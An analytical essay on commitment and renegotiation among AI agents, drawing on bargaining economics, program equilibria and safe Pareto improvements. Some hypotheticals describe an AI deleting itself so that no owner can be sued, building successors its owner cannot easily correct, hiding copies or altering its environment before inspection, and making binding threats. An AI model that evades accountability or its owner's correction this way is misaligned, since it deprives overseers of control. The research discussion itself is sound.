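Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, consider two principals who each publicly announce a contract with a delegate and can then secretly change it. Each delegate knows something about itself that its principal does not. The announcements can still influence play, depending on how one delegate's best action changes with the other's and on whether the opponent's actions directly help or harm each principal. Corts and Neher (2003), in *Credible Delegation*, study firms that delegate decisions to other firms under contracts that outsiders cannot see or that the parties can change. They find that delegation is a credible commitment if and only if the principal uses several delegates with separate owners. Each delegate must then worry that the principal will renegotiate with the others, which limits the contracts it will accept.

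### Who can agree to change a successor

When an AI system builds a successor, something it has designed takes the place of the worker in Dewatripont's model. The economic models do not deal with successors, so what follows applies their reasoning to a new case. Suppose agent A builds a successor to demand 60 of the 100 units that A shares with agent B.

If A keeps running and can still change its successor, its commitment is weaker than the incumbent's contract. The incumbent has to buy the worker's consent before it can accommodate the rival, whereas A needs only B's agreement to call off its successor and split the 100. A could also renege by retreating without asking for anything in return, which would not require even B's consent.

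A might therefore delete itself once the successor is running. This removes one party that would want to reopen the deal, but the successor may want to reopen it too. If A copied its own goals into the successor and added an instruction to hold out for 60, the successor would prefer 50 to the 0 it gets in a deadlock, so it would have the same motive as A to drop the instruction. A would have to build a successor that sees no value in any share below 60. Even then, B might offer it something else it wants, such as computing time. Schelling's house seller uses the same tactic when he pays the holder of the bet to release the buyer. The commitment is safe from B only if the successor wants nothing that B can supply, and A may find that hard to guarantee for a system that acquired its goals through training.

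The opposite approach is to build a successor that cannot agree to anything. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats a delegate with irreversible instructions as a device that commits its principal to a strategy. A short program that demands 60 and cannot consider other terms would be such a device. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that the possibility of renegotiation makes rigidity valuable, because parties who cannot adjust an early decision later may be able to keep an agreement they would otherwise have renegotiated away. They add that rigidity can harm the parties when new facts arrive afterwards. If A and B both build rigid programs that demand 60, they lose the 100 and nobody can recover it.

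Rigid devices can also act on false alarms. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses Soviet nuclear control systems in which sensor readings alone could presumably trigger retaliation, with little human involvement. The post notes that nuclear deterrence has nearly led to mistaken launches because of unforeseen details such as unusual weather. A simple device is easy to understand, but its designers have to anticipate the conditions in which it should not act.

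If the successor's owner can retrain it, neither its goals nor its inability to consent gives much protection. B can take its offer to the owner, who can change the successor's goals regardless of what the successor wants. The owner is like the incumbent, but has no worker to pay. Gerratana and Koçkesen's bargaining game suggests one exception. An owner who cannot tell what B demanded may refuse the successor's request to concede, suspecting that the successor has made a mistake or struck a private bargain. That protection disappears if the owner can read the successor's record of the negotiation, or if B can prove to the owner what happened.

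### Whether an AI could prove that it has committed itself

All of these arrangements require B to know what A has built. According to Leskelä, early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would have clean designs and could verify one another by reading source code, or by letting a trusted third party read it. Program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs, formalise this idea. Some authors went further and suggested that two transparent systems could merge their goals. People cannot do anything like this, so if AI systems could, they would be able to make much firmer commitments.

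Leskelä doubts that it will be possible at first. Most recent progress has come from training large systems in complex environments, and the resulting systems may be as hard to interpret as a human brain. AI systems may also differ from one another far more than people do. Humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them for social life, so they may be better at showing honesty than AI systems trained in different ways by different developers. Leskelä expects this to change over time, because advanced systems could redesign themselves to be easier to interpret and so become better at making commitments. The post's latest references date from 2020, and it offers arguments rather than tests.

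The comparison with the roundworm *C. elegans* is weaker than it looks. Leskelä observes that researchers have mapped the connections between the worm's 302 neurons but still cannot explain most of its behaviour. However, that map does not record everything needed to run a working copy of the worm. An AI that receives another system's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds, can run an exact copy of that system. The AI could then put the copy in imagined situations, including ones where betrayal would benefit it, and observe what the copy does without understanding how it works.

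If a network abandons its commitment in one situation in 10,000, a thousand random tests of this kind will miss the weakness about nine times in ten. If A shares its successor's weights to prove its resolve, B can also search privately for an argument that makes the successor concede, then use that argument in the real negotiation. Leskelä makes the related point that a method that explains how a system reaches its decisions does not necessarily let an observer predict them in a particular negotiation, especially if the system is more capable than the observer or tries to mislead it.

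Even if B could read A's weights perfectly, B would learn only what that network will do while it is in charge. A could edit the network after the inspection, or could have arranged beforehand for another system to take over if talks failed. Leskelä raises the second possibility, noting that a system may have secretly changed its environment before making itself readable, and that checking for this would take considerable resources. B would have to confirm that A has no hidden copy, other access to the resource or helper instructed to intervene. A could deal with later edits by giving control of the resource to an outside program that obeys only the network B inspected. The commitment would then depend on that program and on the people who can change it.

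B does not need complete certainty, however. Suppose A demands *d* of the 100, and B thinks there is a probability *q* that A has kept a hidden way to reopen talks. If B gives in, it gets 100 − *d*. If B holds out, it gets 50 when the hidden option exists and the two split equally, and 0 otherwise. B should hold out only if

50*q* > 100 − *d*.

If A demands 60, B gives in unless it thinks a hidden option is more than 80% likely. If A demands 90, B holds out as soon as it thinks a hidden option is more than 20% likely. A can therefore support a modest demand with imperfect evidence that no hidden option exists, but needs much stronger evidence for an extreme demand.

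Leskelä considers ways for agents to get better evidence. Several AI systems could jointly build an arbitrator much more capable than any of them to judge whether each one intends to keep its promises. No single system could easily bias an arbitrator they had built together. But the arbitrator would have to keep growing as they improved, and it might take more resources than the agreements justify. Using existing trust would take fewer resources. If A and B understand each other because they share components, and B and a third agent, C, trust each other because of their history, A and C could verify their agreement through B. Leskelä thinks sophisticated versions of this remain speculative.

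The post also distinguishes threats from cooperation. An agent that would gain from a trade has reason to help verify its partner's commitment, but the target of a threat gains nothing by helping to prove that the threat is real, and may refuse to inspect anything. Leskelä gives the example of a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable promise to kill the hostages. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because the target can understand them without much cooperation. If this is right, mutual inspection would help AI systems keep trade agreements more than it would help them make threats. The argument is weaker when two agents make rival demands, because each may want to check whether the other has committed before choosing its own demand.

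### Comparing AI systems with people

Whether visibility helps or harms a commitment depends on who can inspect the delegate. If B can verify what A's delegate will do, the delegate's instructions can influence B in a way that hidden instructions may not, and an AI may be able to show far more of its inner workings than a person can. But in Gerratana and Koçkesen's bargaining game, the commitment survives because the principal cannot see the offer her delegate received. If she could read an AI delegate's logs, she would know that the offer was only 1 and would agree to accept it. Dewatripont and Maskin show that parties may choose not to install available monitoring for this reason. Compared with people, AI systems therefore have an advantage when the counterpart can inspect them and a disadvantage when their own principal can. The evidence for both effects comes from formal models of firms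 and human delegates.

Easier bargaining makes the problem worse. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, cite economists who speculate that AI agents could sharply reduce the cost of reaching agreements. The same would apply to undoing them. Schelling and Davis proposed defences that depend on the expense of gathering many people, and software that can contact thousands at once would erode them. Faster offers would also shorten the delay that lets private information deter a rival. Do and Miklós-Thal (2020), in *Opportunism in Vertical Contracting*, model a related problem, in which a supplier is tempted to strike new deals with some buyers at the expense of others. The size of the problem depends on how quickly each supplier-buyer pair can react, both in absolute terms and relative to other pairs. None of these works measures how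 much AI agents would reduce bargaining costs. Attar and colleagues' contract does not depend on slow bargaining, because it punishes the principal for making an offer at all.

Reputation is probably a weaker safeguard for individual AI agents than for people. Wyse and colleagues argue that because people can create and end AI agents at will, such agents may lack the stable reputations that sustain long-term cooperation. Leskelä adds that any agent with long-term goals may behave honestly while little is at stake and break its word once the stakes are high enough. That worry applies to people too, and it is weaker when an agent expects many small dealings rather than one decisive one, because the agent then has more to lose at each step. Many copies of one AI model may also share a reputation, since how one copy behaves is evidence about the rest, while one person's record is little evidence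 about strangers. That could make the problem milder for a widely used model, at least until its developer updates it. These points are all arguments rather than empirical findings, and reputation in any case protects mainly against reneging.

Legal liability does little to stop renegotiation, whether people or programs made the contract. It can discourage reneging, because courts can order people and firms to pay for breaking a contract. But an AI system generally has no property of its own to lose, so the injured party has to sue whoever owns or operates it. If that owner is easy to find and able to pay, liability works much as it does for a human employee. If an agent has deleted itself and left behind a successor that nobody admits to owning, there may be no one to sue, and reneging becomes easier than it would be for a person. None of the economic models includes liability for AI agents,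 so this comparison relies on general legal principles.

An owner's power to override an AI agent makes the problem worse. An employer can dismiss a negotiator who refuses to give way, but cannot quickly change the negotiator's preferences. The owner of an AI system may be able to retrain, copy or replace it, and a counterpart who knows this has reason to wait and deal with the owner. As in the entry game, a commitment loses its force when the people who could cancel it would gain by doing so and face no obstacle. How far real owners would use this power is an open question. An owner who gave it up to strengthen the commitment could no longer correct a system whose instructions turned out to be wrong, which Leskelä counts as a drawback of automatic commitments.

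## Commitments between programs that read each other's code

Even if A could show B exactly what its successor would do, the two might still end in deadlock. Game theorists model this perfect visibility with program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. All the actions take effect at the same time. A player's commitment can therefore depend on the other players' commitments.

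### How matching programs cooperate

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two programmers must each decide whether to share some private disk space. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by refusing while the other shares. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's first.

| | B shares | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
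| A refuses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each gain by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1 if they choose their actions directly and only once.

Now suppose both submit a program that shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise refuses. The texts match, so both share and get 3. If B submits any other program, A's program refuses, and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Two programs that always refuse are also an equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

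The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. To make the comparison, a program needs its own text, which it can either receive as an input or reproduce from instructions it contains. A program that reproduces its own text is called a quine, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) credits McAfee with an early discussion of using quines in such games.

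A single irrelevant comment in one copy of the matching program makes the texts differ, and cooperation fails, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that look for a mathematical proof about what the other program will do. These programs can cooperate with programs written differently from themselves, and they never cooperate with one that defects. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright. Each program back up the chain then copies that choice, so both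 cooperate. Against a program that always defects, the simulating program cooperates only with the small probability.

Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium exists for every outcome that the players' strategies can produce and that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the running example, B can hold A to 40 by demanding 60. Both 60–40 and 40–60 meet the condition, so each has a program equilibrium, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other.

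### What the model assumes

The players submit their programs once, at the same time. Each program reads the others exactly, every program eventually produces an action, and nobody replaces a program afterwards. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call this framework idealised and leave relaxing several of its assumptions to later work. *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions that someone could modify the code after inspection as one difficulty for such commitments.

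Suppose A can swap its program after B's program has read it. A submits the matching program, B's program finds a match and shares, and A then substitutes a program that refuses. A gets 5 and B gets 0. If B expects this, B will refuse too, and both will get 1 again. A gains nothing by swapping if B's program reads the replacement, because B's program would then refuse and A would get 1 instead of 3. The commitment therefore works only if the code that runs is the code the other program read. Tennenholtz assumes that one computer runs both programs, which would ensure this. He adds that this computer need not have the authority to carry out the actions the programs select, so someone still has to make the players act on the result.

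In the contest over the 100 units, being able to swap programs hurts the player who can do it. If A can read B's program and then replace its own, B can submit a program that always demands 60, and A's best replacement takes the remaining 40. B gains because only A can still adjust.

Renegotiation, in which both players agree to swap programs, threatens the matching program in a different way. The matching program deters B because any mismatch leaves both players with 1. But once a mismatch has occurred, both would prefer another outcome. Suppose B deliberately submits a program that always refuses, then proposes that both switch to programs that follow a coin toss. On heads both share, and on tails A shares while B refuses. B would get 4 on average and A would get 1.5. If A expects no better offer, it should accept, since it otherwise gets 1. B's average of 4 is more than the 3 it would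 get from cooperating, so the threat of mutual refusal no longer deters it. This problem does not arise in Tennenholtz's original model, because the players have no opportunity to renegotiate.

Exact reading is also a demanding condition. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call it "a strong descriptive assumption", because an agent may be able to question another system without seeing its weights, or may know only which company built it. The matching program can tolerate some error. Suppose A submits a disguised program that refuses, and B's program detects the disguise with probability *r*. A gets 1 if B's program detects it and 5 if not, or 5 − 4*r* on average. Honest cooperation gives A 3, so A gains from the disguise only if *r* is below one half. If A got 11 instead of 5 for refusing while B shared, B's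 program would have to detect the disguise at least 80% of the time to deter A.

In Duclaux and colleagues' model, each program receives a set of probabilities over the programs its opponent might be running. These can range from identifying the opponent exactly to giving no information, as in the ordinary game. In computer experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, they found that more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also produced more cooperation in a simulated population where programs that earn more become more common. In this game, the two players agree on the outcome they would like to reach together, so the experiments don't test whether transparency helps two agents who want different divisions of the same resource.

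*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents can make commitments that people can't, because they can base decisions on one another's source code. The difference may be one of degree, since DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries could write climate bills whose terms depend on the text of other countries' bills. Drafting such a bill would take months and courts would have to interpret it, whereas a program can compare two texts in an instant.

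### Why readable programs can still clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players can fail to coordinate even when all these assumptions hold. In their Scheduling Game, two people each send an AI assistant to arrange a meeting. They meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| | Assistant 2 picks Slot 1 | Assistant 2 picks Slot 2 | Assistant 2 picks Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 picks Slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
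| Assistant 1 picks Slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant 1 picks Slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Person 2 could submit a flexible program that picks Slot 1 if the other program's text is exactly "always Slot 1", and otherwise picks Slot 2. This seems sensible because it gets Person 2's favourite slot from any opponent willing to yield and avoids a clash with one who is not. Person 1 may therefore think Person 2 is likely to submit it. The best reply to the flexible program is "always Slot 1", which gives Person 1 a payoff of 3. Person 2 can reason the same way about Person 1 and submit "always Slot 2". If both do so, the assistants pick different slots and both people get 0, although either could have had at least 1 by giving way.

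Each assistant can read the other's code perfectly, but "always Slot 1" ignores it. A more responsive program would lose the concession, because the flexible program yields only to an opponent that cannot adapt. Suppose Person 1 thinks Person 2 will submit the flexible program with probability *p* and "always Slot 2" otherwise. "Always Slot 1" then earns 3*p* on average. Any other program earns at most 1, because Person 2's assistant will pick Slot 2 whichever of the two programs it runs. Person 1 should therefore submit "always Slot 1" if *p* is above one third.

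The same calculation gives the threshold for A and B. If *p* is the chance that B will take 40, A does better by locking in 60 when 60*p* is more than 40, which means *p* must be above two thirds. The threshold falls as the division becomes more unequal. If the choice were between 80 and 20, A would do better by locking in 80 whenever the chance that B would take 20 was above one quarter, because A has less to lose by risking a clash.

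Reading B's code helps A if B's program ignores A's. A could then submit a program that demands 60 if B's program always takes 40, and takes 40 if B's program always demands 60. This program would never clash with either. It fails if B's program is flexible and gives way only to "always demand 60", because B would then demand 60 against it and A would get 40 at most. The two-thirds threshold therefore applies again, with *p* now the chance that B is flexible.

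Tennenholtz's general programs can clash too. Suppose A submits the version that gives A 60 and B submits the version that gives B 60. Each program detects that the other's text differs from its own and demands 60 as punishment, so both players get 0. Either version would be an equilibrium if both players submitted it.

These examples show that clashes between perfectly readable programs are possible, but not that they are common. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each player does the best it can given its own beliefs, which may be wrong. If both players knew which program the other would submit, neither would choose one that led to a clash. Clashes can happen because the people who choose the programs have to commit before they can read anything, even though the programs themselves can read each other before acting. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner loosen this condition in *Evaluating LLMs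 in Open-Source Games* (2025), where language models rewrite their programs between rounds after seeing the opponent's last version.

### The race to commit first

In practice, agents may not have to submit their programs together, and one that shows its commitment early may change what the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo's post *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a locked-in demand for 60 even if the other agent made the demand because it expected this response. Each agent therefore gains by committing first, and both may commit too early. Kokotajlo compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but both crash if they do so at the same time.

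In Kokotajlo's account, being first depends on whether an agent has already committed when it learns of the other's commitment, not simply on when it commits. An agent that studies its opponent before committing may discover a commitment and give in to it. An agent that commits in ignorance avoids this, so the race rewards agents for committing before they have thought much about the situation.

Delay in verifying a commitment makes the race more dangerous, as in DiGiovanni's case of two AIs that both lock in 60%. Suppose, for illustration, that verification takes one day and each AI plans to lock in 60% at a random moment within ten days, but takes 40% if it verifies the other's demand first. If they commit within a day of each other, which happens 19% of the time, they clash and get nothing. Otherwise one gets 60% and the other 40%, so each gets 40.5% on average, barely more than the 40%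 either could get by conceding at the outset.

A could do better by locking in its demand at the start. B would then clash with it only if B committed on the first day, a 10% chance, so A would expect 54. But B has the same reason to start early, and if both do so, they clash every time. Faster verification shortens the dangerous period, but that does not help if both agents respond by committing sooner.

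Kokotajlo argues that AI systems would be better than people at making lasting threats, because they could alter their own code, and that others would find those threats easier to believe. Leskelä, by contrast, doubts whether early AI systems could verify one another at all. If Leskelä is right, A and B gain less from racing to commit, since a commitment that B cannot verify gives B no reason to back down. The worst case may be verification that is reliable but slow. A then has good reason to commit, because B will eventually believe the commitment, but B may lock in its own demand before then.

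### Why a promise to withdraw does not end the race

DiGiovanni warned that a visible promise to withdraw if the other side has also committed invites a challenge, so adding one does not make an early commitment safe. If A would fall back to 40, B can commit unconditionally to demanding 60 and be sure of getting it.

Suppose each agent demands 60 and chooses whether it will withdraw that demand. If both will withdraw, each gets 40 and 20 goes unclaimed. If only one will, it gets 40 and the other gets 60. If neither will, both get 0. These are the same payoffs as in the original choice between 40 and 60, so the promise to withdraw recreates the original problem, with the same threshold of two thirds.

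More elaborate conditions face a similar difficulty. A could adopt a rule of withdrawing only if B committed before learning of A's demand, but A would then need evidence of what B knew and when. An agent could also refuse to learn about the other's commitments, like a driver who wears a blindfold. If the other driver learns of the blindfold before throwing out his steering wheel, he no longer has a reason to do so. If he has already thrown it out, the blindfold only makes a crash more likely.

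### Whether a better decision theory would avoid the race

Critics of the argument reply that only a badly designed agent would give in to whoever committed first. Suppose B thinks that an even split is fair and finds that A has locked in a demand for 60. Instead of always taking 40, B could accept with a probability slightly below five in six and otherwise refuse. A would then expect slightly less than the 50 it would get from an even split. B can apply the same rule to any demand above 50 by lowering its chance of accepting as the demand rises, so A gains nothing by being greedy, no matter how early it commits. If A has already committed, B expects about 33 under this rule instead of 40. The critics consider that loss worthwhile because a sensible opponent that knows the rule will not make the demand.

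Updateless decision theory is a related proposal, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned what it now knows. Such an agent can refuse a threat without an explicit commitment to do so, if refusing threats was part of that policy. But in DiGiovanni's agenda, deciding to follow this theory is itself a commitment. Kokotajlo likewise compares adopting it to making many commitments at once, and adds that agents have a strong incentive to adopt it as early as possible. He had once resolved to reason this way himself, and later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to make the resolution binding.

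The rule of refusing some unfair demands works only on opponents that adjust their demands to it. If A locked in a demand of 60 before it learned how B would respond, A will not lower it, and both sides get nothing in one dealing out of six. A may also have reasoned as B did and decided never to reward anyone who offers it less than it considers fair. Each agent then sees the other as the one making the unfair demand.

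Reasonable agents can disagree about what is fair. Suppose the resource is still worth 100, but B can use at most 50 of it. The Nash bargaining solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution are two of the rules economists have proposed for dividing such a resource. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two shares, which gives each agent 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Since A could use 100 and B only 50, A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A will demand 67, and B will refuse about a quarter of the time under its rule. In Kokotajlo's own example, two AIs adopt these two standards, commit to punishing heavily anyone who asks for more, and end up at war when they meet years later.

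Defenders of the reply can say that capable agents would foresee this and find a shared standard. That is most plausible for copies of the same AI model, which would probably judge fairness alike, and for problems with an obvious even split. It is less plausible for systems trained by different developers, or for resources that the two sides value differently. An agent also has to decide whether to adapt to its opponent or hold firm so that the opponent adapts, and the better choice depends on its prior beliefs about opponents. Two capable agents with different prior beliefs could each conclude that the other will adapt.

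AI systems may also commit before they are capable enough to apply the better theory. Kokotajlo thinks the incentive to commit early will push them to do so when they know less than they eventually will. He presents the argument tentatively and says he is not certain the problem is big. Nobody in this debate offers evidence about how often advanced AI systems would race to commit. The critics have shown how an agent can make greedy demands unprofitable when its opponent knows its rule and responds to it, but not that two agents with different rules would avoid a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues respond to this risk with renegotiation programs, which leave the original demands in place and reopen the outcome only if those demands clash.

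## Safe Pareto improvements and programs that agree to reopen

Renegotiation programs are one way to bring about a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, introduced the idea with two countries that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country appoints a delegate, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If both delegates raise armies and demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The countries trust their delegates' judgement more than their own, so by default each tells its delegate to do whatever is best for the country. Even skilled delegates may then both demand the desert.

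The countries can change these instructions to forbid both delegates from raising an army and to have them treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the first country's payoff listed first.

| | Default game, with armies | Altered game, as the delegates score it | Altered game, as the countries experience it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
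| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates score the altered game as they would have scored the default one, so they should make the same demands in both. The countries get the same result as before, except that they avoid a war if both delegates demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an altered game an SPI if every original player is certain to do at least as well when the delegates play it as when they play the original game.

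Certainty matters because the countries may have no idea how likely a war is. If they could estimate the odds, they could work out what each expects from the default and agree on a lottery that gives both more. They can agree on an SPI without such an estimate.

Oesterheld and Conitzer do need two assumptions about the delegates. First, delegates never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and deleting such an action does not change how they play. This rules out going unarmed in the default game, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Second, delegates play two games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions can hold together, for example if each delegate looks up its move in a book with one page for every possible structure. But people sometimes choose an option because its label stands out, as Schelling observed, so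 they may play two games with the same payoffs differently. The assumption about deleting actions also becomes implausible if the delegates can make further commitments or appoint delegates of their own, which an AI delegate might well be able to do.

Each country must make its altered instructions conditional on the other's. Otherwise one country could send an army against a neighbour that had promised not to raise one. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that program games make such conditions possible. Each country submits a version of Tennenholtz's matching program, which gives the altered instructions if the two programs' texts match and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that every SPI is the outcome of some program equilibrium, provided the default gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimise its payoff.

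DiGiovanni describes a gap in this justification that Oesterheld himself has pointed out. The altered game is sure to be better than the default, but the countries could have given many other instructions, and nothing guarantees that the SPI is better than those. Agents might therefore accept that the SPI improves on the default and still choose something else.

### Replacing only the clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI for programs instead of delegates. A rule that turns each player's program into a new program is an SPI if, for every pair of original programs, both players do at least as well with the new pair, and for some pair at least one does better. The definition does not single out any default, so it does not matter how the players would have bargained.

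They build such a rule with a renegotiation function, which takes any outcome of the game and returns one at least as good for both players. A renegotiation program combines this function with a default program, the one its owner would otherwise have submitted. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows.

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it and play the result.
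2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If the two functions return the same outcome, play your part of it.
5. If they return different outcomes, play your part of the default outcome.

In the Scheduling Game, the two people clashed by submitting "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2". Suppose they keep these programs as defaults, and each adds a function that replaces any clash with a meeting in Slot 3. Each program checks that the other is a renegotiation program and computes that the defaults would pick Slots 1 and 2. Both functions replace this clash with Slot 3, so the assistants meet then and each person gets 1 instead of 0. If the defaults had agreed on Slot 1, the functions would have left that outcome unchanged.

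Person 1's program does not concede to an opponent that will not renegotiate. Against a program that always picks Slot 2, the check in the first step fails, so Person 1's program picks Slot 1 and both people get 0. It would also pick Slot 1 if Person 2's function turned the clash into a meeting in Slot 2, because the two functions would give different results.

By Proposition 1, if both players use the same renegotiation function, adding it to their programs is an SPI. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the function either leaves the outcome unchanged or improves it. It is harder to determine whether each player, choosing alone, would want to add one.

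### Why a player would agree to reopen

Under one assumption about beliefs, a player never expects to do worse by turning its program into a renegotiation program, whichever renegotiation function it picks (Proposition 2). This result addresses the fear of losing bargaining power, which might lead a player to refuse an improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who expects to do equally well either way chooses to renegotiate, since that leaves more chances to coordinate.

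The proof assumes that no program punishes another for being willing to renegotiate: when two programs do not end up renegotiating, each must treat the other exactly as it would have treated the other's default. The proof then covers each program the opponent might submit. If the opponent's program does not renegotiate, or its renegotiation function returns a different outcome from the player's, the player gets what its default would have earned. If the two functions return the same outcome, the player gets at least that much.

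The Scheduling Game shows how easily the assumption can fail. Person 1 submitted "always Slot 1" in the hope that Person 2 had chosen the flexible program, which yields only to that exact text. A renegotiation program with "always Slot 1" as its default has a longer text, so a flexible program that compares texts literally would pick Slot 2, and Person 1 would get 0 instead of 3. Suppose Person 1 thinks Person 2 has submitted this literal version with probability *q*, and otherwise a renegotiation program that defaults to Slot 2 and accepts Slot 3. Person 1's average payoff is then 3*q* from "always Slot 1" and 1 − *q* from the renegotiation program, so Person 1 should renegotiate only if *q* is below one quarter.

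DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that it is implausible that players would respond differently to a renegotiation program that treats them no differently. Here the punishment is a side effect of the flexible program comparing texts, and Person 2 could remove it by having the program compare defaults instead. But Proposition 2 requires Person 1 to be certain that Person 2 has done so.

### Which improvement to take

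Under Proposition 2, both players will use some renegotiation program, but their programs may not match. Person 1 would like to replace the clash with a meeting in Slot 1, and Person 2 would prefer Slot 2. If each writes their preferred slot into a renegotiation function, the functions conflict and the clash remains. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it repeats the original bargaining problem in the choice of renegotiation functions.

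In DiGiovanni and colleagues' Algorithm 2, each program announces a set of outcomes that it would accept in place of the clash. If the sets overlap, a rule that both programs share picks an outcome from the overlap, choosing one for which no other outcome in the overlap is better for both players. If the sets don't overlap, the clash stands.

Assume that the assistants can also use shared coin tosses, so that payoffs between those in the table are possible. Person 1 could announce the Slot 1 meeting, worth 3 to Person 1 and 1 to Person 2, and every outcome that is no better for either of them. If Person 2 does the same for Slot 2, the best outcome in both sets gives each person 1. If Person 2 also accepts the Slot 1 meeting, Person 1 gets 3. By announcing a set, Person 1 can hold out for the best outcome and still get something if Person 2 refuses it.

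The sets also have to depend on the other player's program. Suppose Person 1's set and one possible set of Person 2's overlap only at the payoffs (2, 0.7), with Person 1's payoff listed first. If Person 1 adds (1, 1) to guard against tougher opponents, and Person 2 accepts it too, the shared rule may pick it, because neither outcome is better for both players. Person 1's payoff then falls from 2 to 1. A conditional set avoids this by including (1, 1) only against programs that would otherwise have left Person 1 with less than 1.

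DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to fight over which rule they share. Whatever outcome one rule would pick, the players can reach it under any other rule by shrinking their sets to that single point. Agreeing on a rule is therefore like agreeing on a programming language, where the players need the same one but have no stake in which one.

### The least that each player can be sure of

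The sets that solve the selection problem are built around the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), which gives each player the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if it cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient payoffs range from 3, 1 to 1, 3, with coin tosses between Slots 1 and 2 giving the payoffs in between. Each person's lowest payoff is 1, so the PMM is 1, 1, which they also get by meeting in Slot 3.

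For agents A and B, the PMM depends on which divisions are possible. If each can only demand 60 or 40, the efficient outcomes are 60–40 and 40–60, and the PMM is 40, 40. If any division of the 100 is possible, including giving everything to one side, the PMM is 0, 0, which is no better than deadlock. A guarantee of 0 would still help if fighting left each agent at −30. In general, the PMM protects agents from conflicts that are worse than complete surrender.

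By Theorem 3, players who follow their own interests can guarantee themselves the PMM. If each player chooses the program that is best given its beliefs, which may be mistaken, and at least one player gets less than the PMM, then each has an extended version of its program that it believes is at least as good. When both use their extended versions, both get at least the PMM.

The extension adds to a program's announced set every outcome that raises the other player to exactly its PMM payoff and gives the program's own player at least its PMM payoff and no less than it would otherwise have got. After the clash at 0, 0, Person 1 adds the outcomes from 1, 1 to 3, 1, and Person 2 adds those from 1, 1 to 1, 3. These overlap at 1, 1.

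The proof has three cases. If Person 2's program accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes. If it accepts one and the programs would otherwise have clashed, Person 1 does at least as well as before, because no added outcome is worse for Person 1 than the clash. If the programs would have agreed anyway, the added outcomes are at least as good for both people as that agreement, and the theorem requires a shared rule that does not make anyone worse off when such outcomes are added. Person 1 therefore never loses by extending the set, and the same is true of Person 2.

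A player cannot safely offer more than the PMM, because doing so would give the other player a reason to refuse. For example, if Person 1 also offered the coin toss worth 2 to each, Person 2 would have a reason to stop accepting Slot 1 and hold out for the toss.

The theorem relies on two assumptions about punishment. The first is the assumption behind Proposition 2, applied to programs that announce sets. The second is that if a player extends its set in this way, the opponent will not shrink its own set in response. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the opponent has no reason to become tougher, because the extension offers it nothing better than the PMM.

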